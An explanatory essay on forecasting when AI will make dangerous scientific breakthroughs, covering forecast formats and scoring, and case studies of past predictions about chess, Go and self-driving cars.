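# Predicting when AI will be able to make dangerous scientific breakthroughs, and what past surprises say about such predictions

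## What is being forecast, and when is an outcome a surprise?

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Governments rely on these forecasts to decide how soon to prepare for new dangers, and AI companies use them to decide when their models will need stronger safeguards. The forecasts have a mixed record at best. Computers mastered the board game Go much sooner than many people expected, while some predictions about self-driving cars were too early and others too late. Mistakes about AI's scientific abilities could do far more harm than mistakes about a game, because a discovery can put many people at risk before anyone has prepared for it.

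A dangerous scientific breakthrough is a new finding or method that would let someone, or an AI system itself, cause large-scale harm. A way to break widely used encryption would count. Such findings can come from ordinary research. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "dual-use science" for work that has good applications, such as in medicine or energy, but that someone could also turn into a weapon.

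General scientific ability is the ability to do original research across many fields, from choosing the question to testing the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, similarly defines what it calls "scientific research automation". Its definition requires performance at the level of a human expert and includes designing and carrying out the experiments. A system that can only prove hard theorems would not meet it.

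That same system might still find a way to break a cipher. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that dangerous capabilities may arrive before general intelligence, however one defines it. So a forecast of when AI will do science as a whole is a poor guide to when it will first discover something dangerous, which could happen years earlier.

### Capability, availability and harm

The clearest current case comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate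 threat to the public.

A prediction that AI would find such weaknesses by the end of 2026 was correct. No evidence supports a prediction that members of the public would be using AI to find them by then, or a prediction of widespread damage. All three predictions could have been worded as "AI will break internet cryptography by 2026", which could mean that some laboratory has the capability, that others have access to it, or that it has caused harm.

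Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI in general, between when a capability first exists, when widely adopted products use it, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these vary widely. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Neither case is much of a guide to capabilities that their owners try to keep secret. For those, the gap depends on how well the owners guard the capability and how soon somebody else finds the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

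An available AI capability leads to harm only if someone wants to cause harm and has the means, and the defences fail. The danger from a new model also depends on its marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which releasing the model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that repeats what any textbook contains adds very little.

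Developers' own safety rules are mostly based on capability. Many companies have promised stronger safeguards at capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability fixed in advance. A forecast of harm comes too late to help decide when to strengthen safeguards. But capability is the hardest of the three for outsiders to observe. Anthropic and OpenAI dated their discoveries only to "recent months" and declined to publish the exact timing, so a forecaster who had predicted a particular month could not check the prediction.

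### Dates, probabilities and order

Most forecasts concern a milestone, a stated task for which people can agree on the date AI first achieved it. A typical example is winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school pupils. Some milestones are very easy to verify. If the task is to prove a theorem, the system can write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. General scientific ability is much harder to verify, and competent judges could disagree for years about whether a given system has it.

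The simplest forecast is a date, usually a median. One person's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and a group's median is the middle answer. Dates are hard to predict even for the people who understand the technology best. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions. When he warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have predicted that a bomb would be ready to test in six years.

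A forecaster can instead give a probability that the event will happen by some deadline, or predict only which of two events will come first. Any of these forecasts can be wrong while the others are right. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives a median date of 2032 for an AI system to prove a certain famous conjecture, and 2036 for an AI system to run a chemistry laboratory for a month without help.

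If the proof comes in 2027 and the laboratory in 2030, her forecasts were five or six years too late, but she got the order right. If the laboratory comes in 2033 and the proof in 2034, both her dates are within three years, but she has made an order error, a mistake about which of two tasks AI would master first. Anyone who had put off building defences against the capability she expected second would then be unprepared when it came first.

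Now suppose she had also put 97% on the proof arriving by the end of 2033, and it arrives early in 2034. Her median missed by only about two years, but she had given the proof only a 3% chance of arriving after 2033. Conversely, a colleague who thought the matter wide open might have a median of 2050 but put 30% on a proof by the end of 2028. If the proof comes in 2027, his median was off by 23 years, even though he had considered an early proof a real possibility. Newspaper accounts of forecasts tend to give the median and leave out probabilities like his 30%.

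Surveys can measure the same belief by fixing a year and asking for a probability, or by fixing a probability and asking for a year. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both forms to ask AI researchers when AI systems would have experiences of their own. The median answer was a 25% chance when the year was fixed at 2034, and the year 2030 when the chance was fixed at 10%. Overall, the results from the two forms did not differ significantly, but people answering in years could not answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier.

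### Where forecasts come from

An expert survey asks many AI researchers the same questions and reports the spread of their answers. The respondents know the technology, but few have a track record as forecasters, and small changes in wording can change the results a lot. Some surveys question the same people repeatedly. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel that collects probability estimates from AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

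In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities that events will happen by set deadlines, and the organisers reward accuracy. Superforecasters are people with a top record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 169 superforecasters and specialists, also rewarded persuasive argument, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

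On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a running estimate of the event's probability. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine their users' forecasts without any trading. Both respond quickly to news, but Sarma and colleagues point to two problems with questions about the distant future. Traders must tie up money for years, and organisers need a precise test for settling each question, which is often less demanding than the outcome people really want to know about.

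Trend extrapolation projects a quantity that has changed steadily into the future. The quantity may be the computing power that developers use to train their models, or the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems. It may also be the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the 2025 figures that Bengio and colleagues report for software tasks, the horizon was about two and a half hours at a 50% success rate but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. Extrapolation works only if the trend continues and the quantity tracks the ability being forecast. Where there is no steady trend, a forecaster may instead use a reference class, a group of past cases that she treats as similar. For example, to forecast when a conjecture will be proved, she may look at how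 long other famous conjectures stood before someone proved them.

Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, so they have better information than most forecasters, but they also have investors to satisfy. Their statements are often too vague to check. For example, Sarma and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as having written in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", a claim that no outcome could have contradicted.

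### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score. For a single question it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Averaged over many questions, a score of 0 is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

The formula gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate, because they can expect the best score by announcing what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p. Given her belief, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Because of the second term, even a forecaster who knows the exact chances should expect a score above zero, unless every event is certain or impossible.

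Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an average score of 0.081 for superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. A person would get about the same score by putting 72% on the right answer every time. Average scores can be compared only between people who answered similar questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones.

An outcome is a surprise if the forecaster gave it a low probability, and the lower the probability, the greater the surprise. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as log₂(1/p) bits. An event given a 50% chance has 1 bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin landing heads. An event given a 1% chance has about 6.6 bits, which is between the surprise of six and seven heads in a row.

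| Probability given | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Surprise if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.15 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 6.6 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | 13.3 bits |

The two measures diverge at the bottom of the table. When an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who said one in ten thousand gets almost the same Brier score as one who said one in a hundred, but twice the surprise. For rare disasters, the difference between those two probabilities is most of what a planner wants to know. A forecaster who said 0% would be infinitely surprised, which is one reason to avoid that forecast. In Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting programs, winners who capped their programs' most extreme probabilities tended to do better than those who did not, probably because a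 single confident mistake can erase a season of gains.

### One surprise and a run of them

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The result therefore carried 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the specialists. Because the specialists gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, it is a weak reason to trust the specialists somewhat more on this subject. It does not show that either forecast was a mistake, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries.

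A single case proves nothing about a forecaster's accuracy if critics choose it after seeing the outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect about five of them to occur, and has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. The fair test is calibration, which means checking whether about one in twenty of all the events she put at 5% happened.

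The direction of a forecaster's misses is more informative than their size. If her median dates are sound, each milestone is as likely to come before its date as after it. The chance that ten unrelated milestones would all come early is then 1 in 1,024, a surprise of 10 bits, so that result would suggest her dates tend to be too late. Five early and five late would give no evidence of bias in either direction, even if some of the misses were very large.

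That calculation depends heavily on the forecasts being unrelated, but AI milestones share causes. If forecasters underestimate how fast computing power will grow, they may be late on mathematics, programming and biology all at once, and ten misses would be closer to one miss counted ten times. This matters for interpreting the finding in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) that over 18 months nearly every group of forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Their agreement is evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, but it comes from one technology over one short period.

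Timing can also make forecasts look biased when they are not. Suppose a 2023 survey gave median dates from 2025 to 2060. At the end of 2026, any milestone with a median of 2040 that has been reached is early, but it is too soon to know which others will be late. Counting only the milestones reached so far would therefore make even unbiased forecasts look too cautious. The count also has to include milestones that forecasters expected by now but that have not been reached.

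## Why was Go expected to resist computers for decades?

The best-known early forecasts about AI were much too optimistic, and the easiest to check is about chess. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with Allen Newell. The published version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and would discover and prove an important new theorem. It also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements".

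Almost any theory in psychology could pass as a qualitative statement. Simon told his audience that a competent judge already found one computer's music interesting. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his other evidence, which included a program for finding proofs, another that played a fair game of checkers, and several that played rudimentary chess. He admitted that there were still very few successful examples.

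Chess had a clear test, which computers failed for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost forty years after the speech.

### Chess without general intelligence

Part of the early optimism may have come from a belief that understanding great chess playing meant reaching the core of human thought. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, according to which the first AI researchers were convinced of this. The book also mentions that anyone at the time could have noticed evidence against it, since some brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.

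The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter started from a similar belief. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no chess program would be able to beat everyone. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. He was therefore predicting that champion-level chess would not come before general intelligence.

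Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the designers of the chess computer Deep Blue, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that Deep Blue typically examined every line of play 12 moves deep, counting each player's move separately. It scored about 200 million positions a second by adding up the values of the pieces and adjusting for where they stood. Hsu thought its score for any single position was probably no better than a middling amateur's judgement, but it made up for that by examining so many positions.

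Deep Blue could only play chess. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not even answer a question about whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis was writing after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, and he credited the win to Kasparov's ability to step back from the game and find the machine's weaknesses. An improved version of Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year.

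Hofstadter assumed that a machine would have to play chess roughly as people do. People rely on judgement because they have time to examine only a few positions, but a machine that examines hundreds of millions needs much less judgement.

### Two obstacles in Go

Deep Blue's critics said that IBM had solved one narrow problem, and many of them proposed Go as a better test. Hsu recalled their prediction that no program would ever challenge the best Go players.

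In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround territory, and can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. The first difficulty for a computer is the number of possible moves. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) gave a figure of about 200 for Go, and later estimates exceed 250.

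The difference compounds with every move. Chess has about 1.5 million possible four-move sequences, and Go has 1.6 billion if there are 200 choices a turn. By the newspaper's figures, a computer as fast as Deep Blue, using the standard tricks for skipping bad lines, would need about five minutes to look 14 moves ahead in chess and a year and a half in Go.

Even after all that searching, the computer would have had no good way to tell which resulting positions to aim for. In chess a queen is worth about nine pawns, so counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a stone is worth something only if the opponent cannot capture it. Hsu estimated that deciding whether a single group of stones would survive could require searching up to a million positions. A typical game may have more than ten such groups on the board, and the fate of one can affect its neighbours.

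Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, gave The New York Times the most famous forecast. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," he said, "maybe even longer." His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. That was reasonable evidence of how far the programs had to go, but not of how fast they would improve.

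Specialists were pessimistic too. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to play "smart like a person". Jonathan Schaeffer, who had been writing game-playing programs since the 1980s, still thought in about 2004 that no computer would beat the top Go players in his lifetime.

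### Random games and trained networks

Go programmers found a way around the scoring problem in the middle of the 2000s. It is hard to say who is ahead halfway through a game, but easy to count who has won at the end, so they had their programs play games out to the end. Schaeffer and two colleagues explained the method, called Monte Carlo tree search, in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, which appeared in 2014. The program repeats four steps as often as time allows:

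1. Starting from the current position, follow promising moves through the tree of positions explored so far, until reaching its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Record the win or loss for every position on the path followed in the first step, and forget the random moves.
4. Add one more position to the tree.

If random games after one move end in a win 73% of the time and those after another move only 54%, the first move is probably better. But a program that always followed the best record so far might abandon a good move after a few unlucky games. A common rule therefore chooses the move with the highest value of

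w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulated games that have tried the move, w is the number of wins among them, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that have had few trials.

The results were much better than anyone had managed with hand-written Go knowledge. In 2009 a program called Fuego beat a world-class professional without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. By 2014 another program, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional on the full board with a four-stone head start, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur. Schaeffer and his colleagues noted that progress had slowed in the previous few years, but they still expected programs to match the best humans eventually.

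AlphaGo, which Google's DeepMind revealed in January 2016, combined this kind of search with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal connections. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict human experts' moves, using more than 30 million from their games, and then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind trained it on the results of games the program had played against itself.

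Each network dealt with one of the two obstacles. The policy network steered the search towards a few plausible moves, so the program could ignore most of the 200 or more legal ones. When the search reached a new position, the value network scored it, and the program combined that score with the result of a quickly simulated game.

Fotland's program in 1997 had also narrowed its choice to between 5 and 10 moves, but it relied on about 1,100 patterns that he had built in. He was right that a Go program would have to recognise patterns as people do. The sceptics of 1997 missed that a program could learn the patterns from games, without anyone writing them down.

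None of the main techniques in DeepMind's Go program was new in 2016. According to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, many Go programs already used Monte Carlo tree search, and some researchers had already tried neural networks. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the magazine that the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined them. A forecaster in 2014 could have known about every technique without knowing how well they would work together.

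### The matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a private match in London. It had also won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which announced the result, reported that experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take "at least another 10 years". Google did not name the experts in that passage and had an interest in making its achievement look early. But Scientific American also reported that many people had predicted ten years or more, and Fotland told the magazine that the leap was "completely unexpected".

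Fotland and Schaeffer then both predicted that Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, would beat AlphaGo in March 2016. AlphaGo won 4–1. The two forecasters were among the best-informed people in the field, were predicting only two months ahead, and already knew the Fan Hui result.

They had some excuse, because Lee was a much stronger player than Fan. They may also have underestimated how much a program can improve in a few months. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in the world, and by October a newer version could win 89 of 100 games against the May version, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

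### Would a trend line have done better?

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, argued that experts could use regular trends in AI performance, including in games, to make predictions. Chess supports their argument. Hsu reported that searching one move deeper added 200 to 300 points to a program's rating, enough to win about four games in five against the shallower version. Faster hardware made deeper searches possible, so a forecaster could use the progress of computer chips to make a reasonable estimate of when programs would reach champion level, without a theory of intelligence.

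For Go, the answer depends on when the forecaster drew the trend line. AI Impacts estimates that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, although the early data are poor. In 1997, someone with a few months' practice could still beat every program. A line drawn through those two points would have put victory over the champions many decades away, which would have mostly supported Hut's forecast.

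By 2014, extrapolating a trend line would have been more useful. Crazy Stone needed a head start of four stones against a top professional. If programs gained one stone a year, they would catch up in 2018, and at half a stone a year they would catch up in 2022. The first date is only two years later than when programs actually caught up, but the second is no better than the experts' guess of about ten years. To choose between them, a forecaster had to decide whether the rapid gains after 2005 or the slower progress that followed was the better guide. Both forecasts also depended on somebody finding another improvement as important as Monte Carlo tree search, because the easy gains from that search alone were running out.

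Hsu came closest on the date. He wrote in 2007 that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", and AlphaGo beat Lee nine years later. But he expected the machine to win by brute force, on hardware that he calculated could be a million times as fast as Deep Blue, and he proposed using search to work out whether each group of stones would survive. AlphaGo used learned judgement instead. Hsu was right to expect much more computing power, but because he was wrong about the method, his correct date is weak evidence that his next forecast would be good.

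### Winning without learning as people do

In the 1997 newspaper article, George Johnson had also predicted that a computer victory at Go would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". After Lee's defeat, Johnson returned to the subject in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Hut told him, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." Johnson no longer thought that winning at Go was such a sign.

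He had learned something about how the machine won, though it is easy to accuse him of moving the goalposts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where people seem to need only a few. The trained program was narrow, but it was better evidence about AI in general than Deep Blue had been, because its makers had used learning methods that could work on other problems.

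Hofstadter and Johnson both mistakenly treated success at one task as proof of general intelligence. This mistake affects predicted dates because anyone who believes that a task requires general intelligence, and that general intelligence is far away, will expect success at the task to be far away too. A forecaster may repeat the mistake by assuming that only an all-round scientist could make a certain dangerous discovery.

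In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked AI researchers about learning Go efficiently, not just winning at it. Their survey asked when a program would beat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". By the estimates in the question's full text, printed in Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself, about 2,000 times as many as the roughly 50,000 Lee had played in his life. When the researchers repeated the question in 2023, the task was not among those that respondents expected to take more than ten years.

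It is unclear whether any program has reached this milestone. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in October 2017, learned without any human games, but it played 4.9 million games against itself in the training run in which it first surpassed the version Lee had faced. That is about a hundred times Lee's total. Go programmers have had little reason to limit their programs to 50,000 games, since a computer can easily play millions more.

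## Why were predictions about driving wrong in both directions?

Most Go experts expected computers to take longer to master the game than they did. The best-known forecasts about driving were also too pessimistic at first, but then became too optimistic. In the early 2000s, it seemed doubtful that a computer could ever cope with traffic. Ten years later, car companies were promising driverless cars by 2020 or 2021, but they didn't deliver them by then.

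### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Levy and Murnane (2004) asked which kinds of work computers would leave to people. They thought computers were good at tasks with known rules, such as deciding who should get a mortgage, and bad at tasks that depend on recognising patterns, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes their remark that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what a driver does in that turn.

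Frey and Osborne took this to mean that nobody could automate driving in traffic, but Levy and Murnane were more careful. In a longer passage, reprinted in Memex's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, they wrote that putting a driver's knowledge into software was "at present enormously difficult" except in highly structured situations, and noted that the boundary between human and computer work keeps moving. They gave no date, so we can't say how many years off they were. Still, few readers of their book would have expected computers to be driving on public roads by the end of the decade.

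A race in March 2004 seemed to support the pessimists. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert in under ten hours. According to DARPA (2014), 15 vehicles started and none finished, and the one that went farthest covered 7.5 miles.

DARPA repeated the race 18 months later, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. A writer for Defense Industry Daily admitted to not having expected a winner before 2010. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city, where the vehicles had to follow California's traffic rules among other moving cars. Six of the 11 teams finished. By October 2010 Google had eight cars on public roads. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that they had driven more than 1,000 miles with no human intervention and more than 140,000 with very little.

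Levy and Murnane had imagined a driver who has to work out the size and position of every nearby object from a mass of images and sounds. Google's cars carried laser scanners and radar, which measure distances directly, so the computer had less need to see as a person does. As with Go, software could also learn to recognise things from examples.

But they had chosen a very hard manoeuvre. To turn left safely, a car has to predict whether an oncoming driver will slow down or a pedestrian will step out. Electronic Design's *No left turn for autonomous vehicles?* (2017) reported that John Leonard, a specialist in self-driving vehicles at MIT, still put left turns near the top of his list of challenges. Computers could already turn left by then, but not dependably enough, and Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, thought engineers would need another five to ten years to perfect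 the manoeuvre, as Eponymous Pickle's *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017) noted.

### Promises for 2020

Frey and Osborne contrasted Google's announcement with the left-turn passage from six years earlier, and predicted that truck driving "will soon be automated". They had seen the pessimists' mistake, but they treated successful tests as a sign that ordinary use was close. Sebastian Thrun, who started Google's project, was more cautious and said that deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google's self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010).

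Several executives committed themselves to dates. Musk's promises below come from Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

| Who | When | Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | None |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | None in service |
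| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Human drivers still provided nearly all |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | July 2020 | "Level 5" cars, which drive themselves in any place or weather | 2020 | None |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2020 | Full autonomy | 2021 | Not achieved |

Because bad forecasts are easy to pick out after the event, Brooks has better evidence: he saved a published list of industry forecasts in March 2017 and has been checking the same list ever since. By January 2021, 12 of its 21 deadlines had passed without success. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions. Eighteen have come due, and none of the 20 has come true.

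That is strong evidence of bias in one direction, but much weaker than 18 independent misses would be. The executives had all watched the same demonstrations and were competing for the same investors. Brooks points out that Musk's forecasts helped Tesla's share price. In October 2025 Musk was still promising 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was talking only of doubling the fleet, which had started at 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat.

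### One success and a hundred million miles

Google's founders set their engineers a test of ten routes around the San Francisco Bay Area, each 100 miles long. A run counted only if the person in the driver's seat never touched the wheel or the brake, but the engineers could retry a route after a failed run. They completed all ten in a year and a half, according to a New Yorker account that Memex quotes.

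In the same account, Thrun estimated that the car could go about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake. He thought the risk was far too high for the public. Yet a car that good would look perfect in almost any demonstration. If mistakes happen at random, once every m miles on average, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−n/m)

Over the 1,000 miles of the ten routes, that gives a 98% chance of no major mistake. Even a car that made major mistakes ten times as often would have an 82% chance of making none.

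A taxi service drives much further. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Over that distance, cars with Thrun's error rate would make about 670 major mistakes, or about seven a day.

Human drivers set a demanding standard. In the United States, slightly more than one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Suppose a company's cars have driven n miles without a death. To be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, the company needs n to be so large that cars with the human death rate would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record. With a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means

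e^(−1.09n / 100,000,000) = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published this estimate for RAND in 2016. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. A single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are much more common, but then they have to assume that cars that avoid minor crashes also avoid fatal ones. An executive who promised in 2016 to have safe driverless cars by 2021 could therefore hardly have confirmed their safety by then through test driving alone.

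Some scientific discoveries are more like the ten routes than like a taxi service, because a single success is enough. An AI system looking for a weakness in a cipher can fail thousands of times before it finds an attack that works, as long as each proposed attack is easy to check. The long delay in driving is therefore a poor reason to expect a long delay before AI makes a dangerous discovery of this kind.

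### Rare situations

Most of the remaining mistakes came from unusual situations. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* gives several examples from the early years of robotaxis. People deliberately confused the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Some cars drove into fire scenes, and one stopped in wet concrete. The essay argues that engineers could discover such problems only in sequence, because a car that can't stay in its lane won't drive far enough to encounter a fire engine.

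These situations took so long to deal with because each one is rare but there are many of them. Something that happens once in a million miles had only a 13% chance of happening in Google's first 140,000 miles. But if there are a thousand different situations that rare, a car will meet one of them about every thousand miles, and engineers who fix the first ten they come across will have removed only 1% of the problem.

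A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a rare event can affect a whole fleet of driverless cars, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at once. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. This procedure had worked well in smaller outages. According to the company's explanation, which Brooks quotes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and some answers came late. Stationary cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service.

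The law also treats a fleet differently from a person. After a bad crash, a human driver may lose his licence. A company that runs driverless cars is responsible for all their crashes, and regulators can take the whole fleet off the road at once. In 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service later that year and shut it down in December 2024.

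In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the sceptics as "ultimately validated", because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. That was premature, since Waymo later expanded to many more cities. But the sceptics were right that regulators could delay a service long after the cars could drive. Waymo got California's approval to expand into San Diego and Sacramento only in August 2026.

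### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The company gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. Hubbard's figures for September show about 357,000 a week in California alone.

Waymo still operates only within set boundaries in each city. In September, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reprinted Bloomberg's estimates, which put the service area at about 50 square miles in Dallas and more than 350 in Phoenix. Waymo keeps extending these areas, and in September it opened in Denver, where snow is common (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). But earlier in 2026 it stopped using freeways for more than two months.

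The cars still need people. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about once every 206 miles. They can answer a question or tell the car where to go next, but they do not steer. Brooks wrote in January that people believed such help came every few miles. The official count suggests it is much rarer, although the count covers only stops and may leave out help given to moving cars. Help per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters.

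Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the same period, or 6.0 per million miles. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, but human drivers do not report most minor bumps, so the rate cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

Self-driving cars are only now covering enough miles to provide evidence about deaths. Waymo's total passed 300 million miles in October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just pass Kalra and Paddock's test. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes country roads and bad weather that Waymo has mostly avoided, and because Waymo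 has changed its software over those miles.

No one has yet shown that the business is profitable, either. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, though some of that loss came from the division's other companies.

### Which forecasters were nearest?

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018, when most of the industry was far more hopeful, and has scored them every year since. He expected the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2021 or 2022 (the year differs between his scorecards). He expected similar services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. He expected a service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within a limited area no earlier than 2032.

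The form of Brooks's predictions helped him. "No earlier than 2028" can be wrong only if the event comes early, while an executive's "by 2020" can be wrong only if it comes late. When a technology is slow to arrive, the first kind of forecast will therefore look better than the second, even if neither forecaster knew much. Brooks would have taken more of a risk by also giving a latest date each time. He did so for only one of his driving predictions, that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031.

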